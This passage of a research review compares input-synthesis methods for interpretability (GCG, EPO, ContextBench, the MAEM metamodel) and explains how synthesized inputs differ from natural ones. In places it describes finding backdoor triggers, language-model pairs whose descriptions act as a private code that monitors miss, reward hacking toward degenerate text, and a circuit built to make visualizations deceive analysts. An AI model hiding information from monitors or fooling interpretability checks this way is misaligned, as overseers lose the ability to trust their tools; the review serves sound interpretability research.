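GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last layers. The two methods tended to fail on different features, which supports the decision to combine them. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features and found that ADAPT's prompts showed the feature's pattern more clearly than GCG's.

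EPO ran for 50 steps with a population of six, while Thompson and colleagues used 300 steps and a population of eight. The table therefore shows which method does best in short runs, and EPO might do better with its original settings.

### Noisy estimates and diverging runs

Cardoso and colleagues then examined why GCG fails. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated new swaps, some from the gradient's lists and some from the language model's predictions. They recorded which swaps raised the activation and how highly the gradient had ranked them.

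Among the swaps from the gradient's lists, a better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, though the largest improvements did tend to come from the top ranks. The gradient also gave poor ranks to many of the useful swaps from the language model's predictions, and the tokens it ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting. These are the counterparts of "yacht" in the example. The gradient was also an imprecise guide in an earlier measurement on text-retrieval models. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), it identified the best replacement 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time.

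GCG may also leave a highly ranked swap untested. With ten positions and 512 listed tokens at each, 5,120 swaps are eligible at every step, and 32 candidates cover at most about 0.6% of them. The rest of the run therefore depends on which swaps GCG happens to draw.

Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt on each of 50 features, chosen to include many hard ones. A feature's final activations differed across runs by a median of 0.20 times its highest activation in a corpus. Starting prompts written by a language model beat starting prompts of random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

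When runs differ this much, repeating a search can help more than refining it. If a single run succeeds with probability 0.3, at least one of six independent runs succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^6$, or about 88%. ADAPT keeps separate groups within a single run for a similar reason.

### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) is a benchmark for methods that modify text to activate a feature or change a model's behaviour. Its largest set of feature-activation tasks uses 205 SAE features. It also includes tasks on rewriting sentences in short stories and finding backdoor triggers.

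Graham and colleagues picked these features by hand from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the features into low, medium and high levels of density, vocabulary diversity and locality, and found at least two for each of the 27 combinations. For Gemma, low-density features were active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens and high-density features on more than 0.5%. The features range from detectors of a single punctuation mark to features for a language, a writing style or a refusal.

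Each method's score on a feature is the highest activation among its fluent outputs, divided by the highest activation in a set of corpus examples. An output counts as fluent if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9 nats. The lower limit excludes text that only repeats a word, which a language model can predict very easily.

Graham and colleagues also developed two variants of EPO that can change many tokens at once, which helps with the two-token trap. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o receives the current prompts every 50 steps, ranked by activation, and writes new ones that follow the same patterns. EPO then continues from these. In EPO-Inpainting, LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, rewrites part of each prompt every 15 steps. The quarter of the tokens with the highest activations stay fixed, and each remaining token stays fixed with probability 25%, so LLaDA rewrites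 about 20 of the 36 tokens on average.

On the 102 Gemma features, EPO-Inpainting reached higher activations than plain EPO on 60% of features and EPO-Assist did so on 57%. These gains are modest, since the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting runs from 50.5% to 69.6% and the interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%. Plain EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features.

### Why the two studies rank GCG and EPO differently

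Cardoso and colleagues found the opposite, with GCG beating EPO on 63.2% of features. Both studies used SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, but they scored the methods differently and gave GCG different resources.

Graham and colleagues counted only fluent outputs. Of GCG's 306 outputs, 124 fell within the permitted range, and GCG produced no valid output for 22 of the 102 features. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when they scored activation, so they counted GCG's gibberish in full.

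Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG on six independent prompts and kept the best. EPO's six prompts belonged to one population, which tends to fill up with minor variations of a single prompt, so EPO had in effect one attempt to GCG's six. The comparison in ContextBench favored EPO, which had a population of eight, while GCG ran as EPO with a population of one. Both had three starting points.

The fluency filter explains only part of the ContextBench result. Without it, EPO still had a higher average score than GCG, 3.33 against 2.18. When Graham and colleagues optimized a feature's average activation over the whole text instead of its peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features even with the filter. The result therefore also depends on the target and the number of parallel prompts.

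De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, compared GCG and EPO as baselines for a model trained to write activating text. GCG and EPO each tested about 76,500 candidates per target. The 64 targets were activation vectors from Qwen3.6-27B, and the score was the cosine similarity between the target and the activations of the synthesized text. GCG scored 0.034 higher than EPO on the raw similarity, which both methods optimized. The researchers then subtracted the model's average activation, which inflates the similarity of any two texts. This gave scores of 0.390 for GCG and 0.396 for EPO, too close to show which method is better. Both scored below the best passage from a corpus of 10 million tokens.

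GCG's text had a cross-entropy of 13.2 nats per token, about the same as random tokens, while EPO's had 4.9. EPO took 932 seconds of GPU time per target, compared with 274 for GCG, mostly because EPO must also compute the fluency of every candidate. So at equal budgets, the main tradeoff is between EPO's more readable text and GCG's speed.

Neither feature test gives much evidence about the rarest features. Graham and colleagues left features active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, or one in 100,000, out of ContextBench because they expected the results to be hard to interpret. A feature active on one token in a billion is 10,000 times rarer than that limit. Among the features they included, vocabulary diversity affected the activations more than density did, but this may not hold below the cut-off. Cardoso and colleagues selected features at different densities but broke their results down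 by layer.

These searches probably also struggle with rare features that respond only to an exact sequence of several tokens. GCG, EPO, BEAST and ADAPT change a prompt mostly one token at a time and keep the candidates that score best. Getting one token of the sequence right may not raise the activation at all, so the search has no signal to guide it to the others. Graham and colleagues offer this explanation for why neither GCG nor EPO recovered any multi-token password in the benchmark's backdoor task.

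## Can a language model be trained to write the activating text?

GCG and EPO search from scratch for every target. At the 274 seconds of GPU time that GCG took per target in the comparison above, covering an SAE with 131,072 features would take about 10,000 GPU-hours. Alternatively, researchers train a language model once to turn a vector into text that activates it. Each new vector then takes only as long as the model needs to write the text.

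### Recovering a text from its activation

The first models of this type were activation inverters. An inverter receives an activation vector that a text produced inside another model and tries to write that text back. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, used one to find out what an activation vector encodes. They reasoned that a vector $z$ encodes whatever is common to the inputs that produce it, or something close to it. That set of inputs is

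$$\{x : D(f(x), z) \leq \epsilon\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the researcher picks.

In one study, researchers saved the activations of many texts and trained a decoder to predict each text from its activation. To interpret a new activation vector, they sampled many texts from the decoder, adding noise to the vector for variety. They then ran each text through the original model and checked whether its activation was within a set distance of the vector. One model they studied counts how often a given letter appears, so for "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" it should answer 8. At the colon, texts with nearly the same activation had the same count but different letters, so the model had kept the count and largely dropped the letter.

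Running each text through the model ensures that every text kept belongs to the set, but the decoder may still miss whole groups of texts that also belong. In one case study, Huang and colleagues checked for such gaps by listing the possible inputs, which is impossible for ordinary language.

The largest model studied with InversionView had 1.5 billion parameters. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended the approach to models with 7 billion, using one generator for many places in the network. On the small model GPT-2, an average of 3.5% of its generated texts missed the target, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. These averages cover 144 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), and InverseScope's miss rate for the worst head was still 31.7%. The generator only had to cover narrow sets of texts, such as sentences beginning "When [A] and [B] went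 to the store".

Unrestricted text is harder to recover. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, recovered about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages from the activation at the last token, and a smaller share of longer passages. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a model's activations at all positions together determine its input exactly, and gave an algorithm that recovers it.

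Inverters have a more basic limitation for rarely used mechanisms, because they start from an activation that some text produced, and a researcher must therefore already have an input that activates the mechanism. A feature's direction is available without such an input, but no text produced that direction. There is no original text to recover, so the task becomes finding any text whose activations point the same way.

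### Training on the subject model's own response

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a generator, the Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM), for this task. MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, or subject model, which is Qwen3.6-27B. Its input is a direction $v$ in the subject model's activations at layer 42, which have 5,120 numbers per token.

The researchers put a placeholder token in MAEM's prompt and add the direction to the placeholder's activation $r$ after the second layer:

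$$r' = r + \|r\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The factor $\|r\|$ makes the added vector as long as the activation already there. MAEM then writes a text $x$, and the unmodified subject model reads it. The score is

$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the subject model's activation at token $t$. One well-aligned token is enough for a high score. For an SAE feature, $v$ is usually the encoder direction, the vector that the SAE compares with an activation to decide how active the feature is. The feature's activation is then $\|v\|\,\|h_t\|\cos(v,h_t)+b$, with negative values set to zero, so raising the cosine raises the activation unless $h_t$ gets shorter.

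Training has two stages. The first is supervised and uses 8 million vector-text pairs. Half of the pairs match a real activation with the short passage that produced it, as in training an inverter. The other half match a feature direction from an SAE with 2 million features with a corpus passage that activates that feature most.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which MAEM is no longer shown a correct text. In each of 300 rounds, MAEM wrote eight texts for each of 2,048 vectors, and the subject model scored them. Training then made a text more likely if it scored above the average of its group of eight, and less likely if it scored below. None of the about 4.9 million texts needed a label from a person or another model.

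The reward has a small penalty for length but no term for fluency, so MAEM could have drifted towards gibberish like GCG's. Its texts stayed about as fluent as ordinary web text, but similar training has produced repetitive or degenerate text. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained an inverter with rewards for the information that its text preserved. After four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, the score for recovered information had risen from 0.458 to 0.608, but the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats had also risen, from 0.6% to 28.4%. In the code for an earlier version of MAEM, *MAEMM*, a bonus for varied texts rewarded degenerate ones until the developers withheld it from texts that failed a fluency check. De Schamphelaere and colleagues have not tested how much they can increase MAEM's reward before its text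 degrades.

MAEM accepts any direction, but the user has to supply it. An SAE gives directions only for features it learned from its training data. Directions can also come from a network's weights, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues used some of these to read planted backdoors.

### Checking a text and checking a description

Most other metamodels describe a vector in words instead of writing text that activates it. A MAEM text is easier to check because anyone with the subject model can run it on the text once and measure how strongly the text activates the vector. A description such as "legal language about contracts" can't be measured this way, so a person or another model has to judge whether it fits.

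Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) are designed to avoid that judgement. One model describes an activation, a second model reconstructs the activation from the description, and the reward is the accuracy of the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether this reward separates true descriptions from false ones. True descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But they scored higher than fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Changing one token of a description moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a reconstruction can also depend on wording that is literally false, when two models trained together use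 that wording as a private code.

Checking a MAEM text confirms that it activates the direction, but doesn't identify which property of the text is responsible or what else would activate the direction.

### Cost per target

MAEM took 3.35 seconds of GPU time to write 64 texts for one target. GCG took 82 times as long and EPO 280 times as long, and each returned a single best string. Covering all 131,072 features of the SAE would take about 122 GPU-hours at MAEM's rate, compared with about 10,000 at GCG's.

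These figures leave out MAEM's training and the separate pass that scores its texts. If training took 1,000 GPU-hours, for example, MAEM would use less total compute than GCG only after about 13,000 targets. A researcher with only a few features would do better to search for each one directly.

MAEM's texts also scored higher on the 64 activation vectors that all three methods attempted. The best of eight MAEM texts had an average similarity of 0.81 to the target, about twice what GCG and EPO reached. MAEM also beat the best passage from a corpus of 10 million tokens on nearly all of these vectors. But the vectors were activations of ordinary web text, which made up half of MAEM's training. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run GCG on the SAE features they used to test MAEM, and in an earlier run on other features, GCG scored higher than a previous version of MAEM. MAEM clearly needs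 less compute, but it is still unclear whether it beats a direct search on SAE features.

### Features that stay silent

The feature test used 512 features from a separate SAE that MAEM had not seen in training, 128 from each quarter of the range of activation density. MAEM wrote 64 texts per feature, and a text succeeded if the feature's activation passed the SAE's threshold of about 1.58. For 58 features (11.3%), the expected highest activation over eight attempts stayed below the threshold. For 33 features (6.5%), none of the 64 texts succeeded.

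| Density of features | Fired, one text | Fired, best of 8 | Fired, best of 64 | Best of 8 relative to corpus peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% | 0.23 |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% | 0.94 |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Densest quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% | 0.89 |

The last column gives the median ratio of the highest activation from eight MAEM texts to the highest in the 10-million-token corpus. Of the 33 features that never fired, 31 were in the rarest quarter.

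Generating more texts with MAEM helps surprisingly little for the rarest quarter of features. If each of these features had a 50% chance of firing on each text, at least one of eight texts would activate the feature more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure is 62%. MAEM must therefore activate some rare features almost every time and others almost never. Repeating the search helps more with GCG, because its results vary a lot between runs.

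De Schamphelaere and colleagues found the same trend in the SAE with 2 million features, using features they had kept out of MAEM's training. The best of eight texts activated 18% of features in the rarest quarter and 79% in the most common quarter. They suggest that features in a larger SAE are narrower and so harder to activate, but they have not tested this. Nearly all of these features had fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens, or once per 800,000 tokens. A mechanism active on one token in a billion would be 1,250 times rarer than that.

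Most of the features MAEM failed on were not rare on that scale. In a larger random sample of 1,998 features, MAEM failed on 231. Half of those had fired at least 2,760 times in a scan of 60.8 million tokens, or about once every 22,000 tokens, and their highest activations were typically several times the threshold. Corpus search easily finds text that activates such features, so a lack of activating text does not explain why MAEM fails on them.

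Failure rates also vary with the kind of feature. The table below groups features using a blind labelling of what their corpus passages have in common. The last column is for a language model that saw 16 corpus passages for each feature, but not its direction, and wrote eight new texts.

| Type of feature | MAEM, about 2,000 features | MAEM, 512 features | Language model with passages, 512 features |
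|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a template | 37.7% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Copy of earlier text | 34.4% | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Formatted numbers | 27.3% | – | – |
| List or table | 25.2% | 29.2% | 3.4% |
| Named entity | 14.2% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Word | 4.5% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Topic | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

MAEM almost always activates a feature for a topic, but it often fails when the feature depends on layout or repetition. It failed most often on features that respond to whitespace in a particular position (56.8%). The token on which a feature peaks does not explain these failures, since features that peak on punctuation, digits or whitespace failed about as often as all the others (10.6% against 11.7%). MAEM seems to miss the structure around the token. Its failed texts were coherent but about something close to what the feature responds to.

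The language model's results show that ordinary text can activate most of these features. It activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of features, compared with 62.4% for MAEM. With one text per feature, the two methods did equally well overall. The language model did better with more attempts because they found new ways to activate a feature. However, it started from passages that already activated the feature, and no such passages would exist for a mechanism that no corpus activates.

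### Does a direction carry enough information?

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained MAEM on passages that activate the features it had missed. In the random sample, this fixed 26 features but broke 304, raising the failure rate from 11.6% to 25.5%. They also tried training focused on clusters of similar failures, but the failure rate rose slightly even on the 195 features used for that training, from 87.7% to 90.8%. Mixing in features that MAEM already handled reduced the damage but did not fix more of the failures.

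They conjecture that the problem is the metamodel's input. A single direction may not specify the context in which a feature fires, and then any metamodel given only that direction will struggle with the feature. Suppose a feature fires on the line break after the third row of a table. Its direction might resemble the activations at many line breaks and give a metamodel no indication that a table has to come first.

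The direction and the subject model's weights together determine the feature's activation on every text. The conjecture is therefore about what a metamodel can infer from the direction in one pass, without searching. The failed retraining is consistent with this conjecture but is weak evidence for it. All three attempts used supervised training on a model already tuned by reinforcement learning, and they damaged features unrelated to the failures, so the training method may be at fault.

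The conjecture predicts that NLAs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about an activation vector) will also fail unusually often on the features MAEM misses. If they described these features correctly, the problem would be specific to MAEM. If they also failed, the cause could still be something else the metamodels share, such as how they receive the vector.

Running GCG or EPO on the same features would help separate these explanations, because both use the subject model throughout the search. If they succeeded where MAEM fails, a direction would be enough for a search to find activating text even when a metamodel can't. Failure would be harder to interpret, because features that depend on a whole table or a repeated passage are probably hard for token-by-token searches too.

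## How far from ordinary inputs do synthesized inputs fall?

GCG's prompts look nothing like ordinary text, while MAEM's texts look much like it. To judge whether an input is off-distribution, a researcher has to compare it with typical natural inputs, because almost any long text is improbable. A language model typically gives each token of an ordinary passage a probability of about 1 in 40, so a particular 32-token passage has a probability of about 1 in $10^{51}$, however natural it reads.

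### Measures of distance

For a single text, the usual measure is cross-entropy per token. Thompson and colleagues found that short passages from the Pile averaged 3.7 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 40 per token. GCG's strings for Qwen3.6-27B averaged 13.2 nats, or about 1 in 540,000.

Average cross-entropy can hide a single very strange token. If a 32-token passage averages 3.7 nats per token, replacing one token with a 13-nat token raises the average only to about 4.0, assuming the other tokens keep their values. Graham and colleagues add that cross-entropy is lower for generic sentences and repeated words, and that it depends on which language model is used to measure it.

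Researchers can compare how often each token appears in a collection of synthesized inputs with how often it appears in a corpus. This reveals a preference for rare tokens but ignores word order, so ordinary text with its words shuffled would look normal by this measure.

KL divergence compares the whole distribution $q$ of inputs that a method produces with the natural distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(x)] - H(q).$$

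The first term is the average total surprise of the method's outputs under $p$. The second, $H(q)$, is the entropy of $q$, which measures how varied the outputs are. For natural text the two terms are equal and the divergence is zero. A method that always returns the same ordinary 12-token sentence has zero entropy, so its divergence is the sentence's total surprise, about 44 nats. Cross-entropy per token does not distinguish this method from a corpus.

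### The closest distribution with a given activation

Suppose a researcher wants inputs whose average activation is $m$, which is higher than the natural average. Many distributions meet this requirement. The one closest to $p$ in KL divergence is the exponentially tilted distribution, the target of EnergyDPS:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big].$$

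Here $s(x)$ is the activation, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Tilting multiplies each input's natural probability by a factor that depends only on its activation, so two inputs with the same activation keep their natural relative frequencies.

Zhou and colleagues give a short proof. Take any distribution $q$ with average activation $m$. Since $\ln q_\beta = \ln p + \beta s - \ln Z$, its divergence from the tilted distribution is

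$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta m + \ln Z.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \geq \beta m - \ln Z,$$

with equality only if $q = q_\beta$. The right-hand side is the same for every $q$ with average $m$. It remains to choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ itself has this average. The average rises steadily with $\beta$, so only one value can work.

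The cost is easy to calculate when natural activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their density is proportional to $e^{-s^2/2}$, and tilting gives

$$e^{-s^2/2}\,e^{\beta s} = e^{\beta^2/2}\,e^{-(s-\beta)^2/2}.$$

The tilted activations are therefore normal with mean $\beta$ and variance 1, and $Z = e^{\beta^2/2}$. The KL divergence from the original distribution is $\beta \cdot \beta - \beta^2/2 = \beta^2/2$, so an average activation of 6 corresponds to a divergence of 18 nats.

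Corpus search instead reaches a high average activation by keeping only the natural inputs above some threshold. If a share $P$ of natural inputs passes, each of them becomes $1/P$ times as probable, so the KL divergence from the natural distribution is exactly $-\ln P$. If activations follow a standard normal distribution, an average of 6 requires a threshold of about 5.84. Roughly one natural input in 380 million exceeds this threshold, so the divergence is 19.75 nats.

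Thresholding moves further from ordinary inputs than tilting does because it excludes every input below 5.84, including those that tilting would keep. The inputs that pass are on average only 0.16 above the threshold, whereas about a third of the tilted activations fall below 5 or above 7. Thresholding is also more sensitive to the target average. Raising the target from 6 to 6.1 removes 46% of the inputs that passed the old threshold, but moves only about 4% of the probability in the tilted distribution. Zhou and colleagues argue that small changes in a threshold can therefore change what a feature seems to mean.

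### Reading the cost as a number of natural inputs

At a divergence of $K$ nats, it takes roughly $e^K$ natural inputs to find one suitable input. For a threshold this is exact, since $P = e^{-K}$. For the tilted distribution it is approximate. A typical draw is about $e^K$ times as probable under $q_\beta$ as under $p$, so natural sampling reaches the same region about once in $e^K$ attempts. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a general version of this for importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution to represent another.

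The approximation is good only when the ratio $q_\beta/p$ varies little. In the example with an average of 6, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 6, so the estimate of $e^{18}$, or 66 million inputs, could easily be off by a factor of 400. It is too low, because only one natural input in a billion has an activation above 6. If the corpus is too small, reweighting gives nearly all the weight to the few passages with the highest activations.

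| Average activation | Tilted cost (nats) | Threshold cost (nats) | Natural inputs per one above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 280 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.4 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.3 million |
| 6 | 18 | 19.75 | 380 million |
| 8 | 32 | 34.0 | 600 trillion |

If each token counts as one input, a corpus of 10 million tokens should contain about eight examples above the threshold for an average of 5, and probably none for an average of 6. The 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 SAE should contain about a hundred for an average of 6. No existing corpus would be large enough for an average of 8. A corpus of $N$ tokens can be expected to contain events as rare as about 1 in $N$, which corresponds to $\ln N$ nats, so making it a thousand times larger adds 6.9 nats.

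SAE features are zero on most tokens, so their activations aren't normally distributed. If a feature is active on a share $\epsilon$ of tokens, a distribution of inputs that always activates it has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ from the natural distribution. For a feature active on one token in a billion, this is 20.7 nats. If no natural input activates the feature, the divergence is infinite.

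A synthesized prompt gives only an upper limit on how far from $p$ inputs must be to reach a given average activation, because the tilted distribution is the closest one that reaches it. For example, GCG may return extremely improbable gibberish for a feature that responds to a common word and so is not rare.

### Why a single best input is untypical

As $\beta$ grows, the tilted distribution concentrates on the inputs with the highest activation, and how natural they are matters less. In the limit, this becomes unconstrained maximization, except that inputs with zero probability under $p$ remain excluded.

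Adding a penalty helps, but the search still returns only one point of a distribution. EPO's objective $a(t) - \lambda H(t)$ contains the term $\frac{\lambda}{n}\ln p(t)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Multiplying the whole objective by $n/\lambda$ gives

$$\ln p(t) + \frac{n}{\lambda}\,a(t),$$

which is the logarithm of the tilted distribution with $\beta = n/\lambda$, apart from a constant. A perfect search would therefore find the most probable text under that distribution. For a 12-token prompt, EPO's range of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 corresponds to values of $\beta$ from 120 down to 1.2.

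The most probable input can be very unlike a typical one. For example, an image might have 1,000 pixels whose brightness varies independently around grey, following a normal distribution with variance 1. The most probable image is uniformly grey, but typical images have a squared distance from grey of about 1,000. A bound derived by Zhou and colleagues implies that the chance of an image lying within half the typical distance from grey is below $10^{-61}$. Nearly all images are speckled, although each speckled image is less probable than the grey one.

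Text has a similar problem, since a string of repeated words can have a much lower cross-entropy than ordinary prose. ContextBench's lower limit of 3 nats per token excludes such strings, but a text within the permitted range can still be atypical.

### The tokens in optimized prompts

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared the tokens of natural and optimized prompts. They started from a natural prompt and used GCG to find a second prompt that would lead the model to produce similar continuations. They had the training corpus for two models, so they could check how common each token was. These were Pythia-1.4B and a small model that they trained on simple children's stories, with whole words as tokens to make the prompts easier to read.

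For the prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the optimized counterpart began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat". On both models, optimized prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data. Token frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The optimized prompts had fewer high-frequency tokens than this law predicts.

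Melamed and colleagues also calculated the normalized entropy of the tokens, which is 1 if all tokens are equally common. On the story model, it was 0.90 for the optimized prompts and 0.71 for the natural prompts. On Pythia, it was 0.93 for the optimized prompts and 0.80 for the natural prompts. They suggest that rare tokens may give the optimizer a stronger signal because the model has learned less about them.

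Leftover tokens could have a similar effect. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a token drawn uniformly from it is usually rare, and GCG gains little by replacing one that hardly affects its score. Melamed and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and found that one token in each prompt typically had a much larger effect than the rest. In the "Bee Squeak" prompt, removing the final full stop changed the model's predicted continuations by 16.2 nats, while removing "Bee", the next most influential token, changed them by 2.8. Natural prompts showed the same pattern, and the influential tokens in both kinds were mainly punctuation and nouns.

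These prompts were chosen to reproduce a model's output, so the figures may not hold exactly for prompts chosen to activate a particular feature, although the search method is the same.

### The dispute over fluency penalties

Cardoso and colleagues question the view in EPO and ContextBench that a good method should produce fluent inputs. Attackers want fluent prompts partly because some defences block text with high cross-entropy, but researchers trying to activate an SAE feature face no such filter. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty might help in two other ways, by steering the search away from poor local maxima or by making the resulting prompts easier to interpret.

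For the first test, they reran GCG on 50 features, chosen to include many difficult ones, with fluency weights $\lambda$ of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights lowered the activation across the whole set. Even a perfect search would reach lower activations as $\lambda$ rises, because it gives up activation for fluency. They hoped the penalty would help an imperfect search enough to make up for this loss, but it did not.

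For the second test, the raters who compared ADAPT with GCG also rated prompts from GCG with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples). These prompts scored about the same as prompts from GCG without the penalty. Without the penalty, ratings rose with activation ($r = 0.645$), and almost all prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any corpus example were easy to interpret. The relationship was less clear at lower activations.

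Cardoso and colleagues tested interpretability at only one penalty strength. The difficult features came from the last three layers, where activations tend to be largest, so a penalty weight of 1 may have been too small to matter much. They also measured the correlation across features. A feature that responds to a single word is probably both easy to activate and easy to recognize, which would produce a correlation even if raising a given feature's activation did not make it more readable.

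The raters also saw an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples, so they judged whether a prompt matched a known pattern. A researcher studying a mechanism that no corpus text activates would have to infer the pattern from the prompt alone. Fluent prompts might help more in that case, but neither study tests this.

In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues favour fluent inputs partly because they have a different goal, which is to find inputs that could cause bad behaviour in deployment. They argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur there and harder to detect. They also expect fluent inputs to reveal more about the underlying mechanism and to represent patterns that generalize. The interpretability result from Cardoso and colleagues bears on the claim about mechanisms, but not on whether an input is likely to occur. An unreadable prompt can correctly show which word a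 feature detects without showing whether users will ever trigger that feature.

ContextBench also defines fluency loosely. Human ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy on a subset of its texts ($\rho = 0.94$), so cross-entropy orders texts sensibly. But an average of 9 nats per token corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,100 for each token, typically 200 times lower than in the Pile passages. An output can therefore count as fluent in the benchmark and still be very unlikely to appear in ordinary use.

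The two groups differ less in practice than in argument, since ADAPT itself applies a fluency penalty late in its runs.

### How natural MAEM's texts are

De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured the fluency of MAEM's texts with Gemma-4-31B, a model that had no part in producing them. The targets were the activations at the last token of 400 held-out passages. MAEM's texts were slightly more probable per token than those passages. Choosing the best of 64 texts instead of taking one raised the average similarity to the target from 0.80 to 0.87 without making the texts less fluent. The best passages from the 10-million-token corpus were as fluent as MAEM's texts but had a similarity of only 0.60.

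A language-model judge also rated MAEM's texts at least as coherent as the source passages in 67% of pairs. MAEM's texts ranked above the original model's continuations of the source but below passages found by corpus search.

MAEM's reward did not encourage this fluency, so much of it probably comes from the supervised stage, in which MAEM learned from real passages. The test also used activations that real text had produced, so each target had at least one natural passage close to it. An SAE feature's direction may have no such passage, and MAEM's outputs may be less fluent for the features it fails to activate.

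Fluent text can still differ from the inputs that normally produce an activation. When the target activations came from Greek passages, a language classifier recognized MAEM's best texts as Greek only 36% of the time, compared with 84% for the best passages from a Greek corpus. MAEM had trained only on English. De Schamphelaere and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier was failing on short texts or text in another language could come close to the same activation.

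MAEM's texts are also less varied than natural ones. Cross-entropy does not measure this difference, but KL divergence does. Across about 2,000 SAE features, the estimated number of effectively distinct texts among eight outputs for the same feature averaged 2.2 for MAEM, 2.9 for corpus search, and 3.4 for a language model that had seen 16 corpus passages for the feature. MAEM's reward does not favour texts that differ from one another.

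## Does a network process synthesized images the way it processes photographs?

A network can process a very unusual input in the ordinary way. For example, a classifier may recognize a child's drawing of a cat with many of the same units it uses for photographs of cats. What we can learn about a unit from a synthesized image therefore depends on both how improbable the image is and how it activates the unit.

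In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied whether networks process feature visualizations, the images that activation maximization produces, the way they process photographs. They built networks in which photographs and visualizations activate the same unit through different paths, checked whether the paths also differ in an ordinary network, and proved limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's maximum.

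### The fooling circuit

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. To show that the standard method is unreliable, they added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The circuit's output unit, A, responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

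The circuit has six units. D and F already exist in the network and respond to donuts and feathers. E is the output of a small extra classifier that reads the image and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization. Writing each unit's letter for its activation, the other three compute

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is at least as large as any activation of D or F. On a photograph, $E = 1$, so B is zero and A equals F. On a visualization, $E = 0$, so C is zero and A equals D. The table shows this for made-up activations and $k = 100$.

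| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Photograph of a donut | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise at the start of a search | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Finished visualization | 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Gradient ascent on A starts from noise, where C is far below its threshold and contributes no gradient, so the search increases D's activation and produces an image of a donut. This works only if E correctly identifies the image as synthesized at every step. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images taken from all stages of earlier visualization runs, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly.

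They then gave every unit in the last layer its own copy of the circuit, so that each unit's visualization showed the pattern for a different unit. They could also make a visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter whose weights contained the picture. Altering the whole layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss occurs because E misclassifies roughly one photograph in 300 as a visualization.

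### Silent units

Geirhos and colleagues also fooled visualization without a classifier, using units that stay at zero on every training image. They call these silent units. In one layer of the classifier ResNet-50, they added such a unit, $\Delta y$, to each existing unit $y$:

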